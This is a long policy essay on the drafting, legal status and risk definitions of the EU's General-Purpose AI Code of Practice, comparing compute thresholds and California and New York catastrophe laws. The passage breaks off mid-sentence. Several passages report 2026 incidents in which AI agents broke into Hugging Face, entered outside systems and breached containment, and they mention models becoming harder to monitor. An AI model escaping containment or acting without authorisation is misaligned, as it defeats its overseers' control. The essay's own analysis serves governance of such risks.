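| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

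Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, was already leading an international scientific report on AI safety, and Privitera was working on it with him. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament. Peukert and Castets-Renard are law professors. Several of the others had worked on severe risks from AI before the Office picked them, which probably affected what the drafts emphasised. An equally qualified panel with more specialists in discrimination or labour law might have written a different text.

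Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, and participants could comment on each one in writing and in online meetings. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft and less than three weeks on the third. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

With about a thousand participants, the process was too large for open discussion. Corporate Europe Observatory describes meetings in which participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office usually took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, though they could react with emojis. Voting can identify common concerns, but it is a poor way to hear from a specialist who has noticed a mistake.

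### What the safety chapter asks for

Two of the Code's three chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most capable models and contains ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces them, along with a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote them. A company that signs the chapter adopts a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks. It looks for four kinds of risk that the experts specified and any others it can identify, tests the model, and decides whether the risks are acceptable using criteria it sets and justifies itself. It also has to protect the model against misuse and theft, make particular managers responsible for risk, and keep records. By the time it releases a model, it normally has to send the AI Office a report explaining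 why the risks are acceptable.

The commitment on serious incidents has the most precise numbers. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. No experiment could show that ten days is the right deadline for reporting a death. Legislators had already set deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days in the Act for incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The experts extended these to the models the Code covers and added the five-day deadline.

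### What changed between the drafts

The rule on outside testing caused one of the longest disputes. The Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It does not require the testers to come from outside the company. The first draft of the Code, however, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*.

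Companies wanted outside assessments to be optional. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned that compulsory ones could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. Industry lobbyists also argued that the science of testing AI was young and that few outsiders were qualified to do it. These are factual claims, and they had some merit in early 2025, but they are a better argument for giving companies time to find an evaluator than for letting companies test only themselves.

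The third draft kept the duty to get outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought safeguards in general had become much weaker since the first draft, but it welcomed the fact that companies would find it harder to excuse themselves from outside assessment. Industry bodies still called the assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, civil society groups objected that outsiders would assess only the risks on a company's list, because companies would choose many of the risks to examine.

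In the final text, outside evaluators have to test a model unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed, or unless the company has searched early, for example through an open call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. A company that finds nobody must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This looks like a fairly good answer to the complaint about bottlenecks. The duty also became narrower. The first draft's heading referred to independent assessments of "systemic risk and mitigation", while in the final text outsiders run model evaluations. They can report what a model did in their tests, but the company alone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

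The drafts show what changed more clearly than they show why it changed. No study settled whether outside testers find dangers that a company's own staff miss. The dispute was mostly about how much proof to demand and from whom, and the experts chose to demand more than the Act clearly required.

Protection for whistleblowers, by contrast, became weaker during drafting. The first draft had a separate measure on it. In the final text, telling staff about the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliating against them are only examples of what a "healthy risk culture" might include. The law seems to have been the main obstacle. The EU already has a directive on whistleblowers, which the Code leaves untouched, and a voluntary code cannot give employees new rights that a court would enforce. The chairs mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in their statement and asked the AI Office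 to open its own channel for anonymous reports. The Office, which had the authority the experts lacked, has since launched a whistleblower tool.

The experts also dropped their planned numerical measures of compliance. The industry paper said these key performance indicators would create perverse incentives, and LexisNexis (2025) reports that the third draft removed them. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gives the chairs' view that the Code had to balance clear commitments with flexibility as the technology changed. There is a good technical case for flexibility, since a test that is hard for one year's models may be trivial for the next. But without indicators, the text relies on words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", which the company interprets first, though the AI Office can disagree afterwards.

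### Approval, legal weight and signatures

The experts could not put the Code into effect. The AI Office and the AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, had to assess whether it covered the Act's obligations. The Commission and the Board approved it in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The Act also allows a stronger step, an implementing act that gives a code "general validity" throughout the EU. A committee of member-state representatives votes on such an act. In *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), Covington expected one to follow, but the August approval was only a finding that the Code is adequate.

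Companies can comply with the AI Act without signing the Code, but they then have to show that their own methods meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code does not bring a formal presumption of compliance, and providers can rely on it only until a standard replaces it. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the underlying rules up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It takes the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine.

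OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, though Google warned that the rules could slow Europe down. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code's over-reach would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, five months before the text was final.

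### Did academics make law without Parliament?

In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the Code would in effect be law. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as "part of EU law", and Ebers expected it to treat the Code the same way. Standards bodies must follow a regulation on how they work, but the Code's drafters had only Article 56, which contains few procedural rules. Ebers thought that academics, many with no training in law or standard-setting, were writing part of EU law without input from Parliament or oversight from member states. He also objected that compulsory outside assessment went beyond the Act. An implementing act may not add to a law, so the Commission could not lawfully use one to approve such a duty.

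Some of this is overstated. Parliament and the member states passed Article 56 themselves, knowing that it left the detail to others. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists briefings for the AI Board, meetings between the Board's members and the chairs, and an invitation from Parliament to the chairs in December 2024. The member states' representatives then had to judge the finished Code. The chairs stress that the Code is voluntary, and a company that thinks outside testing goes beyond the Act can decline to sign and argue its case.

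Ebers's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. Under the regulation on standards, Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, but it had no such right over the Code. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that in March 2025 several members who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, who had led for Parliament, wrote to the Commission to express "grave concern". They thought the drafts were weakening the Act, whereas Ebers thought they were adding to it. Whoever was right, these members could do little more than send a letter. British MPs can at least vote on a carbon budget drafted by experts, though they cannot amend it.

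### Did the companies get privileged access?

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of favouring a few American companies as the drafting ended. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They wrote that the companies had private meetings and were the only participants to see the latest version of the text. They also wrote that some officials had come to measure the Code's success by who signed it, so a company could press for changes by hinting that it might not sign.

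The companies had separate access from the start. The AI Office held workshops where model providers met the chairs, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 US companies made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited. The Office had promised to share the minutes with all participants, but participants told the investigators they never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them to expect only minor changes by that point.

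Outside pressure on the Commission was growing too. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the Code. The investigators also obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one. The third draft made that change. This suggests that the lobbying papers had an effect but does not prove it, because the experts may have had their own reasons. The drafts also softened several copyright duties that the companies had opposed. However, the same companies asked for outside testing to be optional and did not get this.

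The official explanation for the workshops, given in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), is that providers are the Code's main addressees under Article 56. This is partly convincing, because people who draft a rule for training and testing large models need to know what developers can do, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies. Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. But the experts could have asked the companies for facts in meetings with public minutes. The need for technical knowledge does not explain why only some participants should see a near-final text, when most of the remaining decisions were about how strict to be.

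Chatham House defends the process overall, calling the drafting transparent and inclusive and saying that the experts have given other governments a "playbook" for making democratic decisions about AI. It argues that EU rules still have influence, since most large companies signed despite their protests. Yet it asks the AI Office to publish a review of what went wrong, including which meetings should have been open and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies. That request is reasonable, but if the process needs such a review, it was less transparent than Chatham House's praise suggests.

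A voluntary code always gives some power to the companies expected to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could avoid this by approving a strict code with or without their signatures. They thought the Commission was using less leverage than it had.

### Did open wording hide policy choices?

Kutterer and Karathanasis argued that the most important choices lay outside the Code, in phrases the Act left undefined. Their main example is "general validity". The phrase could mean only that the Code counts in every member state, or it could make the Code work like a German wage agreement that the state extends to a whole industry, so that a voluntary text would bind companies that never signed it. In early 2025 the Commission had not said which reading it preferred, so companies had to decide whether to take part without knowing. Kutterer had spent 15 years at Microsoft,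 but the uncertainty also affected civil society groups, which needed to know whether they were negotiating a voluntary guide or a binding rule.

Another such choice concerns who has to follow the safety chapter. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but they warned in their statement that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Duties that are reasonable for Google could be too heavy for a much smaller firm, so the Commission's choice to raise the threshold or keep it will partly determine how strict the Code is.

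Open wording has advantages in a field that changes every few months, and Kutterer and Karathanasis themselves want the Code to remain a "living framework". It can also leave a choice with the right people. The Commission and the member states should decide whether a voluntary text should bind everyone, and it would have been worse for 13 experts to settle that in a glossary. The problem is that nobody had to announce or defend the choice during the drafting.

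The experts did better on this point than the Commission. In their statement, the experts call their own chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but most of the statement is about what they could not decide. They asked the Commission to narrow the scope, review the chapter regularly (for example, every two years), and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Weinberg wanted scientists to say where their part of a question ends, and the statement is a good example.

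### Experts in enforcement

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts in August 2027. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

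Three other bodies take part in applying the Act, and each has a different claim to be heard.

| Body | Members | Whom they speak for | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Themselves | Advises on general-purpose models and warns of systemic risks |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society and others | Commercial and non-commercial interests | Gives general advice to the Commission and the AI Board |
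| AI Board | Representatives of member states | Their governments | Coordinates how countries apply the Act and assesses codes of practice |

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel in June 2026, and its members serve in a personal capacity. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge. If the Panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Office may then demand documents or test the model, but it is not required to do either.

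So far the Panel has mostly helped by contributing questions. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models were involved in other incidents. After a special meeting with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 9 October, the Panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

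Writing such questions takes expertise, because an official who does not know how a test environment works may not know what to ask about a breach. It also takes some judgment about what matters, such as whether a model that found a way out of its test environment but did not use it belongs on the list.

The Advisory Forum openly represents both commercial and non-commercial views. In November its members elected a chair for each, both for two-year terms. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, as the commercial chair and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as the non-commercial chair. The AI Board met two days after the Forum and adopted rules under which it will also elect a chair for two years. Until now, the country holding the EU Council's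 rotating presidency has chaired the Board.

This arrangement is clearer than the one that produced the Code, in which companies, campaigners and academics all commented in the same crowded meetings and 13 people decided what to do with their comments. An official who hears that a safeguard is too expensive can now tell more easily whether the claim comes from a scientist, a company or a government. The AI Office still sets much of the agenda. It proposed the topics for the Forum's work, while the Panel's members could propose their own topics for discussion.

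Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including test results and the amount of computing power used. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The Panel can recommend such steps, but only the Commission can take them.

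## The definition of systemic risk from AI

The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and companies that sign it have to assess only the risks that count as systemic. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently from finance, where it means the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. A company has to interpret almost every part of the Act's definition to apply it.

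| Part of the definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models | Whether only the most capable models must create the risk, or whether it is enough that they make an existing risk worse |
| It has "a significant impact on the Union market" | How large an impact is significant, and how to count harms that have no price |
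| The impact comes from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | How much evidence makes an effect foreseeable |
| The effects fall on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | How to compare such different harms |
| The effects can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model | How many people or products amount to scale |

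The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard changes over time, because a model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next. Recital 110, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, gives examples of systemic risks. They include cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical and biological weapons, but also harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. Researchers can estimate how often any of these harms occurs, but they can't determine how much loss of privacy counts as a significant impact.

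### From six required risks to four

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed six risks for companies to treat as systemic. The experts later folded one of these, the use of models to automate AI research, into loss of control. The table tracks the other five, along with privacy.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Required | Required | Required | Required |
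| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Violations of privacy | Optional | Company must consider them | Optional | Company must consider them |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) explains how the experts chose which risks to treat as systemic. Besides the legal definition, they looked for harms that happen fast, set off further harms, are hard to reverse, or can be caused by only a few people or events. They also considered whether major international documents recognised a risk and whether a model's developer could assess it. Whether a harm is reversible is largely a factual question, but giving extra weight to fast,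 irreversible harms is a value choice. That choice makes discrimination less likely to count as a systemic risk, because discrimination usually builds up through many small decisions. The test of whether developers can assess a risk favours risks they already study.

The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company should look for risks beyond the required four. The company lists risks that its model might pose, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy violations, child sexual abuse material, environmental damage and concentration of power. It then checks whether each one is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Only the risks that pass get a full assessment, while the four required risks get one without this check. A company could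 therefore list discrimination, note that weaker models discriminate too, and skip the full assessment, although the AI Office could challenge that decision.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

CDT had objected that the first draft put bias last and treated it narrowly, despite extensive research on bias in existing models (CDT, 2024). The third draft made assessing discrimination optional, and the official summary of changes listed it among the "additional risks that providers may choose to assess" (Meyer, 2025). That month, 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT's European office and others wrote to the Commission's technology chief in *Civil society's urgent warning*. They argued that the change replaced a duty to investigate risks with a choice of which ones to investigate, and passed the responsibility to the companies that build on a model.

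The drafters' main reason was legal. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they call the words about the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. The Act's negotiators disagreed. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) argued that capability determines which models the rules cover, and that the providers of those models must then assess every kind of harm the Act lists. They accused the drafters of confusing the test for whether a model is covered with the test for whether a risk is systemic.

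The drafters' reading fits the definition better, since Article 3(65) applies the word "specific" to the risk, not the model. Benifei and his co-signatories quoted the definition's list of harms but not the opening clause, where that word appears. The co-signatories' reading fits recital 110 better, because its examples include bias and disinformation. The negotiators produced both passages, so they are responsible for much of the ambiguity.

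Their argument about who should resolve it was stronger. They cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that reserve the essential rules of a law for the legislature. The AI Office had raised a similar concern in the second draft, where it noted that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. The Office therefore suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines. But the list stayed in the Code, so experts decided which risks every signatory must assess, subject to approval by the Commission and the member states.

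The third draft also said that other laws, such as the EU's data protection and online platform rules, dealt with these risks better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) checks this claim law by law. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act itself requires fundamental rights impact assessments only when public authorities and some private firms use high-risk systems. So a model can spread a bias to hundreds of products without any of these laws requiring its developer to check for it. Lawyers can settle most of this part of the dispute by reading the statutes, and CDT seems to have the better case.

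Another argument was that discrimination arises in a finished product, such as a hiring tool, and not in the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared models to car engines, since regulators check an engine once instead of certifying every vehicle that contains it. The comparison works for biases that come from training data but not for those that depend on how an employer uses the tool. The drafters also applied the argument inconsistently. They kept manipulation on the required list even though Hugging Face had objected in *EU AI Act* (2024) that it depends too much on context to be evaluated in a model alone.

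The civil society groups also quoted a more practical reason from the chairs' explanation of the draft, which was that building on safety frameworks many companies already used would make compliance easy. The groups replied that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Existing practice is a reasonable guide to what companies can do quickly, but it is little help in judging which harms are most serious.

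### Evidence and priorities

Some of the dispute depends on ongoing research. CDT cites a study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with similar content, one in African American English and one in standard American English. They asked the models to describe the speaker, suggest a job or decide a hypothetical criminal case. Larger models understood African American English better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. This is good evidence that more capable models can make discrimination worse. But the researchers also found the prejudice in small, old models, so on the drafters' strict reading the risk is not specific to advanced models.

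Somebody has to decide whether the strictest duties should cover only new dangers or also familiar injustices that a popular model can multiply, and more research of this kind won't settle that choice. One argument for the narrower reading is that ordinary discrimination law already gives victims a remedy, whereas no lawsuit could repair the damage from an engineered pandemic. Another is that a short list of risks gets more attention than a long one. The argument for the broader reading is that people are already losing jobs and benefits because of biased systems, and often never find out why.

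Putting both kinds of harm on one scale still requires a value choice. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, and also leads employers to reject 50,000 qualified applicants a year because of their ethnicity. The first risk comes to 100 expected deaths a year, but no measurement shows how many unfair rejections equal one death. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, add that percentages can be misleading when applied to rights. If a regulator accepts that 2 per cent of people will suffer discrimination, it accepts that those people do not enjoy equality before the law. They consider the selection of risks itself a value choice and want democratic bodies to make it.

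The final text looks like a compromise. Companies have to consider discrimination and privacy again, but they decide whether either one counts as a systemic risk. Even so, a cross-party group of legislators complained in July about "the weakening of risk assessment" in the last round of changes, according to *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

### Whether the list reflects one research community

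Some critics think the list reflects who took part in drafting it. Hugging Face wrote that the first draft followed the safety frameworks of a few large developers and gave too much space to remote dangers. Hugging Face wanted the list to start with failures of AI systems in critical services, such as an outage caused by faulty AI-written code. After the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure, and described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard. Hugging Face has an interest here, because small developers who share models on its platform would struggle to pay for these assessments.

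Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), traced much of the community behind these concerns to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and to the study of threats to human survival. They described how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions bring people into the field and spread shared assumptions. Members often settle on a view by comparing one another's probability estimates, and they publish much of their work outside peer-reviewed journals. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, which employs Markus Anderljung, one of the Code's vice-chairs.

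The community also keeps somewhat apart from researchers who study bias and fairness. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) examined more than 6,000 conference papers and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. But Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed nearly 400 papers and found that much safety research deals with practical problems in existing systems. The field is broader than its reputation, so it is harder to blame the whole field for the narrowness of the list.

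These studies help explain why certain dangers had well-prepared advocates when the EU needed drafters, but they do not show that the dangers are imaginary. Legislators had also listed weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models in recital 110 before the chairs were appointed, although groups from the same community had lobbied those legislators on the Act.

The evidence for some of the listed risks has become much stronger since the critics wrote. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had compared loss of control to science fiction 16 months earlier. Anthropic's models entered real outside systems in other tests. These incidents are direct evidence for cyber offence, and for at least the early stages of loss of control, since the agents did things that nobody had authorised. The case for listing biological risk rests more on precaution.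 In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. The incidents provide little evidence about manipulation, and Hugging Face's doubts about the evidence for that risk still have some force.

The critics were therefore wrong about loss of control, but their complaint about priorities is still valid. Proof that agents can escape a test environment is a reason to keep loss of control on the list of systemic risks, but it doesn't justify leaving out discrimination.

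### Computing power as a proxy

The AI Act also needs a way to decide which models are advanced enough to pose these risks. Its main test is the number of computing operations used in training. For a language model, researchers estimate this from its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its tokens, the fragments of words in its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also puts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the EU's systemic-risk category.

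Researchers had proposed using computing power because a developer knows the amount before release, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defended it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, but not as a measure of how dangerous they are. Sara Hooker (2024) objected even to using it as a filter, because the relationship between computing power and risk keeps changing. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, above any model then known. Two months later, the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25, which covered GPT-4 and very few other models. Nobody calculated either threshold from an expected harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) said that the EU threshold still captured every frontier model.

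That may no longer hold for California's higher figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If such improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability to a sixth every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is below both thresholds.

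Taken at face value, Kaplan's statement means some of the world's most capable models may fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so its total for a model could be higher than Anthropic's. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies rarely publish the figures, and Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high.

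A training threshold also doesn't count the computing power used to run a model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers let it process at least 30 million tokens. The same model can therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on the token limit, even though the computing power used to train it stays the same. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem with their limit on large releases of radioactive material, which was far stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent.

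The EU can correct its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. This gives elected politicians more control over the threshold, but an outdated one can stay in force longer, and no official can add a dangerous model that falls below it.

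### How many deaths make a catastrophe

American legislators have defined the harm more precisely than the EU has. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", which it defines partly by the number of casualties. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which called the same idea "critical harm".

| Law | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
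| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

Neither state's law includes an explanation for its numbers. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. Their report shaped SB 53, but they did not propose a number of deaths. An earlier version of SB 53 set the number at 100, and legislators negotiated it down to 50. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the lower figure was part of that change. The numbers appear to come from bargaining and copying, with no calculation like the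 one behind the nuclear safety goals.

The two limits also put a dollar value on each casualty. Treating 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion in damage values each one at $20 million, while New York's original figure of 100 valued each at $10 million. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13.7 million. The comparison is rough, because both laws count serious injuries as well as deaths. But an economist could have calculated these values for the legislators, who could then have defended the ratio or changed it.

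The limits on which kinds of harm count may matter more than the numerical thresholds. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, and only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year, they would not meet the definition, but a single attack with an AI-designed pathogen that injured 51 people would. Discrimination does not count, however many people it affects. These are value choices, and elected legislatures made them in public, so voters who disagree know who is responsible. The legislators were less specific about probability. SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident, and leaves developers to decide whether one chance in a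 thousand is material.

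## The level of AI risk that is acceptable

The American laws specify how large a harm has to be to count as a catastrophe, but not how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be. The EU's Code of Practice lets the companies that sign its safety chapter decide both. Under Commitment 4, a company has to set and justify its acceptance criteria in advance, then compare each model's risks with them. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges each systemic risk, and all of them together, to be acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the model back.

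The drafters did specify what the criteria should look like. For the four required risks, a company has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one its model has not reached. It also has to leave a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says this margin should allow for later gains in capability, for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and for safeguards that users get around. But the Code gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable. One company could tolerate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and another 1 in a million, and both could comply if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

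### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Under US aviation guidance, for instance, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. Amazon has set one at the ability to guide a non-expert reliably through making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

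*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a trade-off between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are more principled, because they concern the harm itself and a regulator can apply the same one to cyberattacks and pandemics. But there are few past incidents from which to estimate the risk, and testing what a model can do is much easier than predicting how many people it will hurt. The paper therefore recommends that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

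To turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Suppose also that five groups attempt an attack each year, and that without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 5 in 100,000. A model that doubled each group's chance would add another 5 in 100,000, which is five times the limit. The company could set its capability threshold at the point where a model raises each group's chance by 20 per cent, or build safeguards that stop at least four out of five attempts to use the model for an attack.

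All these numbers are invented. If 50 groups were trying, the permitted improvement would fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. In practice, the number of groups would be among the hardest numbers to find, and nobody can find it by testing the model. Koessler and her colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about attackers, so neither can do the whole calculation alone.

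A company that is barred from releasing a model whose risk exceeds the limit also has a reason to underestimate that risk. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors evaluate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that nobody can skew the total estimate.

Somebody also has to decide which dangers the threshold covers and over what period. US regulators used to limit three dangers from a rocket launch separately, at 30 in a million each, and then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million. The new limit is about as strict as the old ones because it applies to the three dangers combined. A limit on the harm expected within 12 months would suit a company's planning, but it would exclude harm from a weapon that takes terrorists three years to build.

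### Two risks with equal expected deaths

Suppose one model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Another creates a one in a million yearly chance of an accident that kills a million. On average, each costs one life a year:

1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1

1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1

Anyone who counts only expected deaths will consider the two equally bad, but other reasonable rules rank them differently. The American reactor safety committee's exponent of 1.2 gives extra weight to the larger accident. The Dutch nuclear regulator goes further. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, it permits a yearly chance of:

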